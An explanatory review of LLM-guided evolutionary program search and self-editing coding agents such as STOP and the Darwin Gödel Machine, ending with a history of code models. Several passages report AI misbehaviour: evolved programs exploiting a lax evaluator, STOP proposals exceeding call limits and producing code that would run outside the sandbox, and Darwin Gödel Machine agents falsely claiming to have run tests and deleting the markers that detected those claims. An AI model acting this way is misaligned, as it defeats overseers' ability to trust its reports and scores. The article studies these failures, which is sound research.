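- Beating AlphaEvolve's score is a demanding threshold, but the differences around it are tiny. CodeEvolve's best packing of 32 circles beat AlphaEvolve's by about 0.06%.

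### Counting tokens instead of programs

Most comparisons let evolution and independent sampling generate the same number of programs. But evolutionary prompts include earlier programs, so each new program uses more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for). *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in token use in 600 runs of three systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with GPT-5 mini.

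The evolutionary systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. An average EvoX run of 200 programs used about 5.4 million tokens. That is enough for roughly 900 to 1,300 independent samples, but the usual comparison, which gives both methods the same number of programs, would have allowed only 200.

With the same number of tokens, evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where evolution was slightly behind. On the other three, all involving the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. That problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

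Matching tokens instead of programs explains less of this than the title suggests. Even with equal numbers of programs, evolution led by no more than 5% on 11 of the 15 combinations. Matching tokens reduced its average lead only from about 8.5% to 7%.

Checking the winning programs mattered much more. In a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored five times as high as the best independent sample, but it had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions. The evaluator accepted the incomplete schedule. Once Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, AdaEvolve's lead fell to 2%. Selection had also spread the exploit, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

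Evolution led independent sampling by 1% to 4% in these tests. A lead of that size can still be valuable, because AlphaEvolve beat the previous record in circle packing by less than 0.1%. The lead may also grow with a larger budget, since evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared and independent sampling had nearly stopped.

The size of the lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same number of tokens, evolution led by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between computing sites. With GPT-5 mini, it led by at most 5% on the same task.

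Oved, Pony and colleagues found in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) that the number of runs can change which evolutionary system looks best. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best expected score from one run, but EvoX had the best from forty. On a task about scheduling work for language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. Single runs of ShinkaEvolve, or three runs of CodeEvolve, are therefore weak evidence about how the systems rank.

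### What inheritance adds

*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) isolated the part of the loop that builds on the best candidate so far. In each round, a model saw a program or prompt with some of its failures and wrote a revision. In some runs it always revised the original, and in others it revised the best version found so far. Yang and Shi preregistered the experiments, gave both kinds of run the same limit on evaluations, and tested the final versions on cases the search had not used.

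One task was to write a Python function that converts durations into seconds. The starting version understood only a number followed by "s", "m" or "h", but the tests included forms such as "1h 30m", English words and clock times. A model that always revised the original got the same four failures in every round, and the final functions passed 56% of the new tests. When it revised the best version so far instead, other failures replaced the ones it had fixed. These functions passed 96%, with at most 12 evaluations per run.

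Inheritance raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points over seven tasks, but made almost no difference on the two tasks where the model did very well without feedback. Wider feedback did not make up for a lack of inheritance. A model that revised the original after seeing a summary of every failure scored 16 points lower than one that revised the best version after seeing four failures.

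These tasks suit inheritance unusually well because Yang and Shi built five of the seven and left out rules that the model had to learn from its failures. Their search kept only the current best candidate, with no population or crossover, so the gain is evidence for editing the best version, not for keeping an archive or recombining candidates.

A further experiment shows how easily the effect of a prompt can be mistaken for that of a better search method. On a task about classifying bank customers' questions, GEPA, a more elaborate evolutionary system, scored 66%, while Yang and Shi's simple search scored 37%. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to copy useful facts from the feedback into the revision. When a sentence with the same advice was added to the simple search, it scored 86% and used less than half as many tokens as GEPA. On another task, the added sentence lowered accuracy by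 six points.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) also supports building on earlier programs. With 64 proposals per run, evolutionary searches for mobile-network software kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals. However, the comparison did not match the number of tokens each method used, only the number of proposals.

### What changes during a run

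*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines how programs changed during the search. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve with five language models. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. The EvoReplay tool restores an earlier point in a run, so the researchers could repeat a prompt or change a program and score the result.

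For each edit, Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether the model was restoring lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The paper describes the restored lines as identical, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that came back with different numbers, as well as changes only to comments or spacing.

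Restoring an old line isn't always wasteful. One search changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and changed it back a few iterations later, which could be a sensible way to undo a change that didn't help. The figure would be easier to judge with a comparison, such as how often human programmers restore deleted lines when tuning a program.

In a second test, Pelleriti and colleagues examined how much of the later progress came from tuning numbers. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out the numerical settings worth adjusting in each, usually about six. An ordinary optimisation method then tried 24 combinations of values, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs.

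For 15 of these programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score of the whole evolutionary run. Tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one Heilbronn run, evolution finished at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program from the same run reached 0.886. This suggests that a numerical search that takes little compute could replace many late iterations on mathematical problems. Evolution had still produced the programs being tuned, so the result doesn't show that it was unnecessary. Some of the 15 may also have been close to the final score before tuning.

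Changes to numbers were the most common kind of edit, but edits that added or removed a software library, improved efficiency or replaced a core algorithm were more likely to raise the score. The result for libraries is the least reliable because it rests on 104 edits, and libraries were the only category where the language model that labelled the edits did not agree well with a human.

Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs ten times each. The reruns almost never produced the same program, but their median score was 76% of the original's. The researchers' conclusion that the gains are broadly reproducible is too strong without the parents' scores. If a parent already had 95% of its child's score, a rerun at 76% would be worse than the parent.

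### Public and hidden test scores

Each contest problem has public tests for use during the search and private tests for final judging, so Pelleriti and colleagues could check directly for evaluator overfitting. They rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. Both scores improved in nine combinations, the public score rose while the private score fell in another nine, and the private score did not change in the other 12.

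Six of the nine drops were smaller than 70 rating points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

Pelleriti and colleagues say that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. By their counts, three did: EvoX on three of eight, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. With so few problems, a single different result could move a system above or below 30%, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems.

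Gideoni and colleagues used public tests for their ten contest problems, so the simple methods' wins on eight of them might not all hold up on private tests.

### When selection and recombination earn their cost

Selection is most useful when a good program can improve through many small steps that a fresh attempt is unlikely to make all at once. The duration task and the Heilbronn problem are both like this. If the model's first attempts already score close to the best achievable, money is usually better spent on more samples or a better formulation.

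Strict selection may not always be necessary, though. In Gideoni and colleagues' version of the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling scored 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve scored 0.0356, and sequential sampling, which reused earlier programs without favouring the fittest, scored 0.0365. This is only one result, but it suggests that having earlier programs to build on can matter more than the exact rule for choosing them.

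The cost of testing programs also affects the comparison. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens, and generating a program takes 27,000 tokens with evolution and 5,000 with independent sampling. If tests are free, the same budget buys 5.4 independent attempts for every evolutionary one. If each test costs $1, an evolutionary attempt costs $1.027 and an independent one $1.005, so the same budget buys almost as many of either. Comparing by tokens is therefore fair for a packing problem that is quick to test but misleading for a problem that needs hours of computing per test.

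The case for recombination and archives is weaker than that for inheritance. CodeEvolve's ablations support both, but only in a few runs with equal numbers of evaluations. According to Oved and colleagues, Jacob Beck and two co-authors argued in 2026 that repeatedly sampling edits to the best verified solution can replace archives altogether. A sensible approach is to start with independent samples, edit the best one when new samples stop helping, and add an archive only if those edits stop helping too.

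Larger budgets could change these results, since most of the runs were limited to 100 to 200 steps or $20. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold. They cite 2026 work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, at budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment. But a proof checker normally gives no partial credit, so selection may have unusually little information to use in theorem proving.

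## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

In the controlled tests of evolutionary coding systems, a fixed loop improved a separate program. Since 2023, several research groups have had the loop modify its own code instead. Most of these experiments change only the scaffold, not the base model. Benchmark scores often rise, but there is much less evidence that the changed systems also become better at making changes.

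### STOP, an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself if someone supplies a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

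```
û(I)  =  average over tasks of  u( I(u, s, L) )
I_t   =  I_(t−1)( û, I_(t−1), L )
```

Here, I is an improver, L is the language model, s is a starting solution to a task, and u is that task's scoring function. In the second line, each improver rewrites itself to produce the next.

The main task was to work out a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether certain unknown positions contained an odd or even number of 1s, and a few labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 12% of the 25 runs gained 3% or more. The average also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more slowly.

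GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4 (65% to 61%), so its weakness was in editing the improver. Its ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some of its edits, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers and used it on five other tasks without further changes:

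| Task | Score with the original improver | Score with the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden-rule task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that the improver had become better at improving small algorithms. It may not have become better at improving improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues give as one reason individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next.

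Many of the new improvers GPT-4 wrote were search methods. The most common kept several of the best versions and extended each. Others were genetic algorithms, and in the sensible ones the language model did the mutation and crossover.

Some programs scored better, and so were selected, because they exceeded limits on model calls that were not strictly enforced. Another program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, which led the evaluator to report an accuracy above 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues also searched 10,000 proposed improvements for code that would run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. They found such code in 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. Adding a written warning did not lower either rate.

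### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied self-editing to a complete coding agent. The system tests each rewrite instead of proving it useful, as the original Gödel machine had to. Its two benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, with its real Python problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. A round works like this:

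1. **Start with a simple agent.** The first agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other can show a whole file or overwrite a whole file, but can't change a single line.
2. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive, favouring high scores and agents with few working children.
3. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
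4. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the model behind this step.
5. **Test in stages.** The child tries ten tasks. If it does well enough, it gets a larger set of about 50. On SWE-bench, an agent that passes 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive gets 140 more.
6. **Store the child.** It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

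The chance of choosing an agent in step 2 is proportional to

```
weight  =  1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + n)
```

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 20% of tasks and has no children, one that solves 50% and has four, and one that solves 40% and has none. Their chances are about 11%, 24% and 65%. The rule prefers the 40% agent because nobody has yet seen what its children can do.

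The system cannot edit the base model, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the diagnosis prompt. Showing the hidden tests to o1 also risks leaking answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

### What 80 rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks used in the search, so some of its apparent gain did not carry over. The SWE-bench result was not checked on the full benchmark, and all 200 of its tasks come from three projects: Django, Sphinx and Astropy.

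Most of the edits were practical. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and used a model to pick the best patch. One edit made the agent try again if its patch was empty or changed only test files.

These features are sensible, and human engineers had already built many of them. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. So the search started from a deliberately crude agent and caught up with good existing practice. That is impressive for an automatic process, but it is not evidence that the search went beyond existing practice.

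The evolved SWE-bench agent also outperformed the starting agent with other base models. It scored 33.0% to the starting agent's 23.0% with o3-mini, and 59.5% to 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the starting agent's crude tools had been limiting a capable model.

Transfer was much weaker on Polyglot, where the agents had used o3-mini to attempt the tasks during the search. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent scored 32.0% and 35.6%. These differences of about one point are too small to distinguish from noise on a 225-task benchmark. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its score slightly more than 80 rounds of evolution did.

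Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench. A plausible reason is that SWE-bench tasks often require edits to several files, so agents evolved on them develop better editing tools, which are also useful elsewhere.

### What self-modification and the archive contributed

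Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row shows a version without self-modification, in which the starting agent makes every edit. This version still achieved roughly 60% of the full system's gain on each benchmark. The remaining 40% is evidence that edited agents were better editors than the starting agent. The full system also produced more agents that could still edit code, 51.3% compared with 32.5%.

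The version without an archive is a weak control because it has to build on the latest agent even after a bad edit. A version that always builds on the best agent avoids that problem and recovers about 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. It copies the approach of SICA, a 2025 system that promotes its best agent to make the next improvement, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The remaining roughly ten points are better evidence for keeping weaker agents available as parents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

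Differences in cost make the comparison less clear. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. All versions ran for 80 rounds, but nobody tested the cheaper ones with another $12,000. The SWE-bench scores also appear to come from one run of each version. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

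### Faults in the benchmark and in the agents

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

These faults can't easily explain the whole rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model on the same tasks. But better editing tools could also help a model reproduce a fix it has memorized, so part of the gain may be recall. SWE-bench also accepts some wrong patches, so the 50% of tasks on which the tests passed may be higher than the share of bugs the agent fixed.

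The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed an objective in a side experiment. After some agents falsely claimed to have run tests, the researchers gave the system the goal of reducing such reports. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect false reports, despite being told not to change that part of the code. This hid the reports without making them rarer. EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic had exploited a similar weakness, since both systems could edit something that their own scores depended on.

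### How the later systems differ

Several later experiments kept the basic loop and changed one part of it:

| System | What is new | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | It chooses parents by how well their descendants do | Base model, tests, rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Agents can edit the procedure that proposes edits | Base model, tests and, in the main experiments, rule for choosing parents |
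| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | Each edit can draw on a comparison of two attempts | Base model, tests, kinds of comparison, rule for choosing parents |
| Values study (2026) | The agent receives a short statement of values | Base model, the agent's own code, tests, instructions |

Other designs don't use a long search over generations. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem.

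### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that solves many tasks isn't necessarily a good starting point for further edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade (the agent and all its descendants). According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up each clade's successes and failures, draws a random number from a distribution centred near the clade's success rate, and chooses the agent with the highest draw to modify next. Clades with few results have wider distributions, so their agents are still sometimes chosen.

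Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has tried 60 tasks. A solved 30 tasks and its children solved 15 each. B solved 24, but its children solved 33 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would pick A nearly twice as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would combine each agent's results with its children's, giving A 60 successes in 180 attempts and B 90, and would almost always pick B.

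It also tests agents one task at a time instead of giving each new agent a fixed set of tasks. It creates a new agent only when the total number of tests, raised to a power α between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents in the archive. If α is 0.5, 100 tests allow about 10 agents and 400 allow about 20. Promising agents therefore get more thorough testing as the run goes on.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run value of every clade would be enough to imitate the Gödel machine. A real run has only an estimate based on the descendants produced so far. The estimate also doesn't distinguish whether B's children do well because B is a good editor or because they inherited good tools from B and their own edits did no damage. A high clade score is therefore a useful guide for the search but not a clean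 measure of skill at self-improvement.

### An editable improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into an instruction for the next edit, and they designed it for coding. An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing its own code, but getting better at reviewing papers would not obviously improve its programming.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program that can rewrite both. The editing part has access to the code, earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and selects what to change. Over time, it added features such as a persistent memory and a record of how each version had performed.

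The change brought no advantage in coding. In five runs of 80 rounds, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, somewhat below the original system's 30.7%. The starting agent was also weaker. The difference appeared on two other tasks, where the systems ran for 100 rounds. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks the search had not used:

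| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with its diagnosis step rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the starting editor throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine, but the difference between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. Letting the system write its own improvement procedure therefore saved people the work of adapting it, but may not have produced better results than adapting it by hand.

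Zhang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of skill at self-improvement in any of these systems. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training and gave them an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editing part of each agent, let it create up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent. Because the editing part couldn't improve during the test, the gain reflects the skill it already had.

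The median gain was zero for both the original, unevolved editor and editors from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine. The evolved hyperagents produced a large gain, and a further test indicated that nearly all of it came from their editing part rather than their task-solving part.

This is evidence of a transferable skill, but the skill could be fairly narrow. The starting agent scored zero on both grading and paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format. An editor that had learned only to check the output format could therefore make a large gain. A stronger test would start with an agent that already follows the format and see whether the evolved editor still does better. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

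### Comparing two attempts before editing

Most of these systems base each edit on one failed attempt, which may have failed for an unusual reason. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two other kinds of edit. The first is based on comparing the same agent's attempts at two tasks to find a common weakness. The second is based on comparing two agents from different lineages on the same task, so that an agent that failed can learn from one that succeeded. This second kind is a form of recombination in which the failing agent has to work out what the other did better and write its own version, rather than the system splicing their code together.

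Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has many features, each right or wrong, and it succeeds at a task only if all the features the task needs are right. Suppose a failed task needs five features and one of them is wrong. A random pick from the five has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the wrong one. If a second failed task shares only two of those features, including the wrong one, picking between those two raises the chance to 1 in 2.

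The model assumes that the two failures have the same cause. If they don't, the comparison can direct the editor to the wrong place. Liu and colleagues also set in advance how much more often a comparison leads to a successful fix in their simulations. The simulations therefore show how much such an advantage would help, but not whether real comparisons provide it.

On Polyglot, the system raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. Liu and colleagues point out that this is higher than GPT-5's score, with far fewer parameters. But GPT-5's score comes from a public leaderboard, not a run with the evolved scaffold, so the comparison is better evidence about scaffolds than about the two models. The scaffold scored 96.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though much of that may be due to the model.

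### How written values change the result

An agent can use a score to compare programs, but the score doesn't indicate whether to adjust the current program or replace it. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied how values influence self-improving coding agents. They gave agents short statements based on four groups of human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. One control group was told that it had no values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length.

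The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. It worked on six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the number game 2048. Each group made ten runs per task, and each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. The agent could edit its solution, tools and notes, but not its own code, so it modified itself only in a loose sense.

Across all six tasks, runs with openness values tended to do better than runs without values, and runs with conservation values tended to do worse. Liang and colleagues measure this with Cliff's delta, the chance that a run from one group beats a run from the other, minus the chance that it loses. Delta was −0.27 for conservation and +0.38 for openness, which means that an openness run would win about 69% of comparisons if there were no ties. On one programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run.

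These statements were partly advice about how to search. The openness text included the instruction to "prefer the bold transformation ... over the safe incremental tweak", which could easily change the agent's results whether or not it counts as a value. The effect also depended on the task. On 2048, the openness text made no clear difference, while the irrelevant text significantly lowered the score.

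When agents could revise their own values, the differences between groups shrank because performance fell for the best-performing values and rose for the worst-performing ones. Letting agents edit one more part of their instructions therefore did not reliably improve performance.

### Whether the gains level off

None of these experiments ran long enough to show clearly whether the gains would continue. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving during its 80 rounds, and its developers leave open whether more rounds would help. In a version where the starting agent made every edit, the gains slowed much earlier. STOP's reported gains cover only a few rounds.

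A score can stop rising for several reasons. The Mendel Gödel Machine has fewer than seven points left to gain on Polyglot, so its score must soon level off even if the agent keeps improving. On harder tasks, a scaffold may already be getting nearly everything it can from a fixed model. The editor may also have stopped producing useful changes. We could not identify the cause by running more rounds on the same benchmark.

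Repeating the test from *Hyperagents* throughout a run could show whether skill at self-improvement keeps growing. Researchers could freeze the editors from rounds 0, 25, 50 and 75 and give each one the same starting agent, new tasks and budget. If the later editors produced larger gains, the skill would still be growing. If the editors from rounds 50 and 75 produced equal gains, it would have levelled off, even if the main benchmark score was still rising.

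### Retraining the model that proposes the edits

Some systems train the model on the results of its own searches to get past the limits of a fixed base model.

SOAR, which Julien Pourcel and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeatedly trains a model on the results of its own search for programs. The programs are meant to solve ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which a program must turn one coloured grid into another. In each round, the model writes and refines candidate programs, and SOAR trains it on the results before it searches again. Failed programs are also useful for training, because each is a correct answer to a different puzzle whose solutions are the grids it produced. SOAR's scores rose over successive rounds, and it eventually solved 52% of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. The model became better at generating programs, while the verifier and the training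 method stayed the same.

ThetaEvolve, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to retrain a model during a single search on an open mathematical problem, so that edits leading to high scores become more likely. With a model of only 8 billion parameters, it improved on the best known bounds for circle packing and an inequality that AlphaEvolve had also been applied to. The trained model reportedly made faster progress on other problems too, which suggests that it had learned something about improving programs in general.

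Training on search results fails when the search finds almost no good answers. If a model has a 4% chance of answering each question correctly, a batch of 16 attempts at one question will contain no correct answer about half the time. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, tried to produce better training examples for such cases. Their system recombines parts of different attempts, for example by continuing the start of one with the end of another. It also has the model break the problem into smaller goals, so that an incomplete attempt can earn partial credit:

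```
score of a goal  =  α × (own result)  +  (1 − α) × (average score of its smaller goals)
```

Suppose α is 0.5 and a problem has two smaller goals. An attempt that achieves only one scores 0.25 instead of 0. When choosing two parents, the system scores the pair using the better parent's result for each goal. Two attempts that each achieve a different goal therefore score 0.5 as a pair, which makes them good candidates for recombination.

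Xu and colleagues tested this on questions that require combining several facts. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 4.0% to 2.1% and of an 8-billion-parameter model from 6.6% to 5.6%. A version that used tree search barely changed the smaller model's accuracy and raised the larger model's to 7.5%. Xu and colleagues report that their method produces consistent gains on tasks where standard methods fail. These are gains in answering questions, and they do not by themselves show that the next round of search and training will improve the models more than the last.

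## Why specialised code-writing systems gave way to general models

The self-editing agents described so far mostly ran on general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2021, by contrast, the best code generators were models trained mainly on code. General models have since become the usual tool for writing software, though specialised systems are still used for several narrower tasks. AI companies now include much of the specialised training in their main models.

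### From spreadsheets to Codex

FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, writes small text-processing programs from examples. Suppose a column contains "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "A. Lovelace" next to it. Several programs fit this example. One always prints "A. Lovelace". Another prints the first letter, a full stop, a space and the last eight characters, and a third prints the last word instead of the last eight characters. If the user then types "A. Turing" next to "Alan Turing", only the third program works for both names. FlashFill stores all the matching programs compactly by sharing their common parts, keeps those that fit every example, and chooses one with a ranking that favours simple programs. This method is feasible only because FlashFill's designer, Sumit Gulwani, limited it to a small language for handling text.

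DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues introduced in 2016, added a neural network that used a few input-output examples to predict which of 34 functions the program would need. An ordinary search then tried the most likely functions first, which made the search roughly ten times faster. But DeepCoder's programs were short sequences of operations on lists of integers, and like FlashFill, it could only write programs in its own language.

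OpenAI's Codex (2021) wrote ordinary Python from a description in English. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) reports that OpenAI trained Codex, which had up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 GB of code and then on a smaller set of functions from contest sites and selected projects. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.

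DeepMind specialised further with AlphaCode (2022), a system for programming contests. It generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and used hand-designed rules to choose ten to submit. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on the contest site Codeforces. DeepMind built AlphaCode 2 on Gemini, a general model, but kept the large-scale sampling, so it was a partial move away from specialised models.

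### Codex ends twice

OpenAI shut down the first Codex model in 2023 in favour of general-purpose models. The name returned in May 2025 with codex-1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. The new model was a version of OpenAI's general reasoning model o3, so it was much less specialised than the first. It came with agent software also called Codex.

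The gap between the coding models and the general ones stayed small. In Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, scored only slightly higher than GPT-5 and differed mainly in its behaviour. The Codex model answered small requests quickly and worked longer on complex ones. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, according to Mint's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.3-Codex as AI race heats up*.

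OpenAI then dropped its separate line of coding models. *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a single model that includes the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, later confirmed that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex and said that Codex and the main model had been one system since GPT-5.4 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

OpenAI has continued in this direction. 机器之心's *Codex、ChatGPT为何合体？* (2026), a Chinese article from July about the merging of Codex and ChatGPT, put Codex's weekly users at 5 million, more than five times as many as in January. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as an upgrade to both products (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). So Codex is still a product, but it runs on the general model.

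Other companies also promote general models for their coding ability. Alibaba emphasised high scores in coding tests when it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

### Genetic programming against Copilot

GP and Copilot have both attempted the PSB1 and PSB2 benchmark problems. GP gets up to 200 input-output examples, while Copilot gets an English description and the first line of a Python function.

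In their 2021 test, Sobania and colleagues allowed Copilot ten suggestions per problem. It solved 24 of the 29 problems in PSB1 and 15 of the 25 in PSB2. They counted a problem as solved by GP if at least one run in the published literature had solved it. On PSB1, stack-based GP and grammar-guided GP each solved 25 problems, and together they solved 26. On PSB2, all GP systems combined solved 17. This count favours GP, because papers usually report 100 runs per problem and the totals combine results from different papers.

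*A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison fairer by collecting 100 Copilot suggestions per problem in June 2023. Copilot now solved 26 problems in PSB1 and 20 in PSB2, while one well-tuned version of PushGP had solved 25 and 17. The totals are close, but Copilot was far more reliable, with a significantly higher success rate on 28 of the 54 problems, compared with three for PushGP. Copilot's first suggestion was correct for 31 problems.

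Copilot and PushGP performed very differently on some problems. Copilot solved Spin Words, which reverses the long words in a sentence, in 96 of 100 attempts, while PushGP never solved it. On X-Word Lines, PushGP succeeded in 91 runs and Copilot in one.

Copilot's code was also easier to use. Its Fizz Buzz programs had a median of about nine lines, compared with about 30 for a grammar-guided GP system that also wrote Python. GP's programs were more varied, with 100 different structures among 100 Fizz Buzz programs, compared with 13 among Copilot's 100. Sobania and colleagues see this as a sign that GP can find new strategies, although some of the variety probably comes from useless code.

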